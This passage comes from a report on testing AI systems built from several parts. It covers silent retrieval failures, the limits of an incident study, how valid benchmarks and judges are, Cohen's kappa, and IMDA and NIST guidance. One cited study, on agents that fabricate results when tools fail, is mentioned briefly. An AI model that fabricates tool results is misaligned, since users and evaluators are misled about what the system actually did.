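| Integration (the data that passes between parts) | 24 | Values that change type between programs |

About half of the incidents (51%) were silent, meaning the system passed its health checks while giving wrong output. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for representing text, but the system still used the old model for questions. The search kept returning documents, though most were now irrelevant, and the answers stayed fluent. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

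The counts don't show how common each failure is in general. Ninety-seven of the incidents come from public issue trackers and reports for 12 open-source projects, mostly related to the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. The other 53 are anonymised reports from a few organisations. An incident qualified only if it had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted an engineer, so the sample leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed or explained. The silent failures in the sample took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes, and the true average for silent failures is probably longer.

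At least one incident cannot have happened as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality test. In the standard number format that both languages use, those are the same number. Readers can't check the anonymised reports, so this error is a reason for some caution about the details of the other incidents.

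Paul and Nandy also report that using three or more of their recommended protections, such as quality checks between parts, cut average repair time by 71%, from 28.7 minutes with unstructured monitoring alone to 8.4 minutes. These figures come from one six-part test system they built, not from the 150 incidents. They injected one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran 100 trials per fault with and without each protection.

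The paper acknowledges that unstructured monitoring is a naive baseline, since many teams already use standard retries. The test faults also came from the taxonomy used to design the protections. The 71% is therefore an estimate for one laboratory system facing the kinds of faults it was designed to handle. The list of failure modes is more useful because a team can consider what its own system would do in each case.

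### Can the test itself be trusted?

A person can score the answer to a billing question by looking up the right amount. Tests of agents are harder to score, and many use a second model to play the customer and a third to grade the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews the errors that each step adds.

Some test tasks are flawed even before grading. Caban cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a popular benchmark. Such an agent costs almost nothing to run, so every comparison should include one as a baseline.

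Simulated customers can also affect the result. In a study that Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. Tests with them understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A change of simulator could easily mask a wrapper's gain of 2.6 points, so testers should use the same simulator for every version of a system and confirm the result with a sample of real conversations.

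Judges need a test of their own. Raw agreement with people is a poor measure, because two graders who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure is 0 for the random graders and 1 for perfect agreement. In one comparison that Caban cites, two people scored 0.835 with each other. Agreement with people was 0.567 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.432 for a panel of three models, and 0.049 for a rule that looked for matching text. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no measure of this kind.

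Judges agree more often when they are asked a narrower question. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges agreed on 67% of 216 runs (kappa 0.58) when sorting them into types of behaviour, and on 94% (kappa 0.91) when comparing the final answers with known correct ones.

Agreement doesn't make a grade correct, however. If the question is about the capital of France, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will always mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

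Caban proposes multiplying together the share of validity that remains after each of the three sources of error. If the tasks keep 70% of their validity, the simulated customers 80% and the grading 75%, the whole evaluation keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a way of thinking, not a proved theorem. The calculation assumes that the three losses are independent, and if they aren't, 42% isn't a reliable upper limit. For example, if the percentages are the shares of tasks that escape each flaw, 70% of tasks are sound when the flaws overlap as much as possible, and only 25% are when no task has more than one flaw.

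The inputs are uncertain too. Caban applies the 38% from the airline tasks to the same benchmark's shopping tasks. He also could not find a suitable measure of grading quality for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, so he doesn't calculate a total for any of them. The idea's practical use is to show that a team should measure all three steps, since good grading cannot make up for bad tasks.

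### What official guidance asks of systems

Official guidance has begun to address testing the application as well as the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The report notes that much existing testing work focused on model safety, while connecting a model to a company's data and software creates more places for failure. IMDA's guidelines of January 2026 draw on that project.

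The guidelines set no universal pass mark, because a medical app needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation sets its own threshold before testing. It may use a model to grade answers, but the model should supplement human experts, who review a sample of its grades. The guidelines suggest at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, 50 results without an error indicate only that the error rate is below about 6%, and 200 indicate that it is below 1.5%. Tests of this size can find common faults but cannot rule out rare ones.

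The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models and applications in separate programmes. Its ARIA evaluations test applications that NIST can reach through an interface (NIST, 2025). Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July, tests models on data that their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Testing on hidden data is good practice for systems too, for the same reason that a check should never have access to the ground truth.

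NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, open for comment from August to 6 October 2026, sets out a method for designing tests of models and agents around an organisation's own goals. An earlier NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March and focuses on what models can do. A response from Princeton University urged NIST to add reliability, because capability scores don't show whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.

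Guidance on agents is the least settled. The NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document on AI evaluation excludes agents on the grounds that their reliability, the software around them and the design of the test environment raise further questions. None of these documents legally requires a company to test a composed system or prescribes a removal test for every check.

### When to test again

The whole system needs a new test when its model changes, even if the new model scores better on its own, because the wrapper's fix and break rates change with the model. It also needs one when a supplier updates the model that acts as judge. Nilayam and Nayak also advise measuring again after large changes to prompts or the search index.

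For smaller changes, one proposed method helps a team decide which parts to retest. The team runs a fixed set of questions before and after the change and measures how much the altered part's output shifts. It uses past data to set a limit, which is the size of shift that usually disturbs the next part by more than its normal variation. If the new shift is below that limit, the team can skip the next part's test.

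This saves work, but the measure doesn't show whether a difference is an error. Nilayam and Nayak's formula for numbers gives a change from $60 to $50 a score of only 0.17, and a correct answer in new words might score higher. A change that affects bills therefore needs checking against the correct amounts, however low its score.

The test set can also go out of date. Engineers on one of the systems in *QUIVER* raised the number of passages the search returned from 10 to 20 but did not update the expected results, which then covered at most half of what the search returned. This made three parts of the system look worse than they were, and tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. A phone company that changes its late fee has to update the answer key on the same day, or its tests will mark the old fee as correct.
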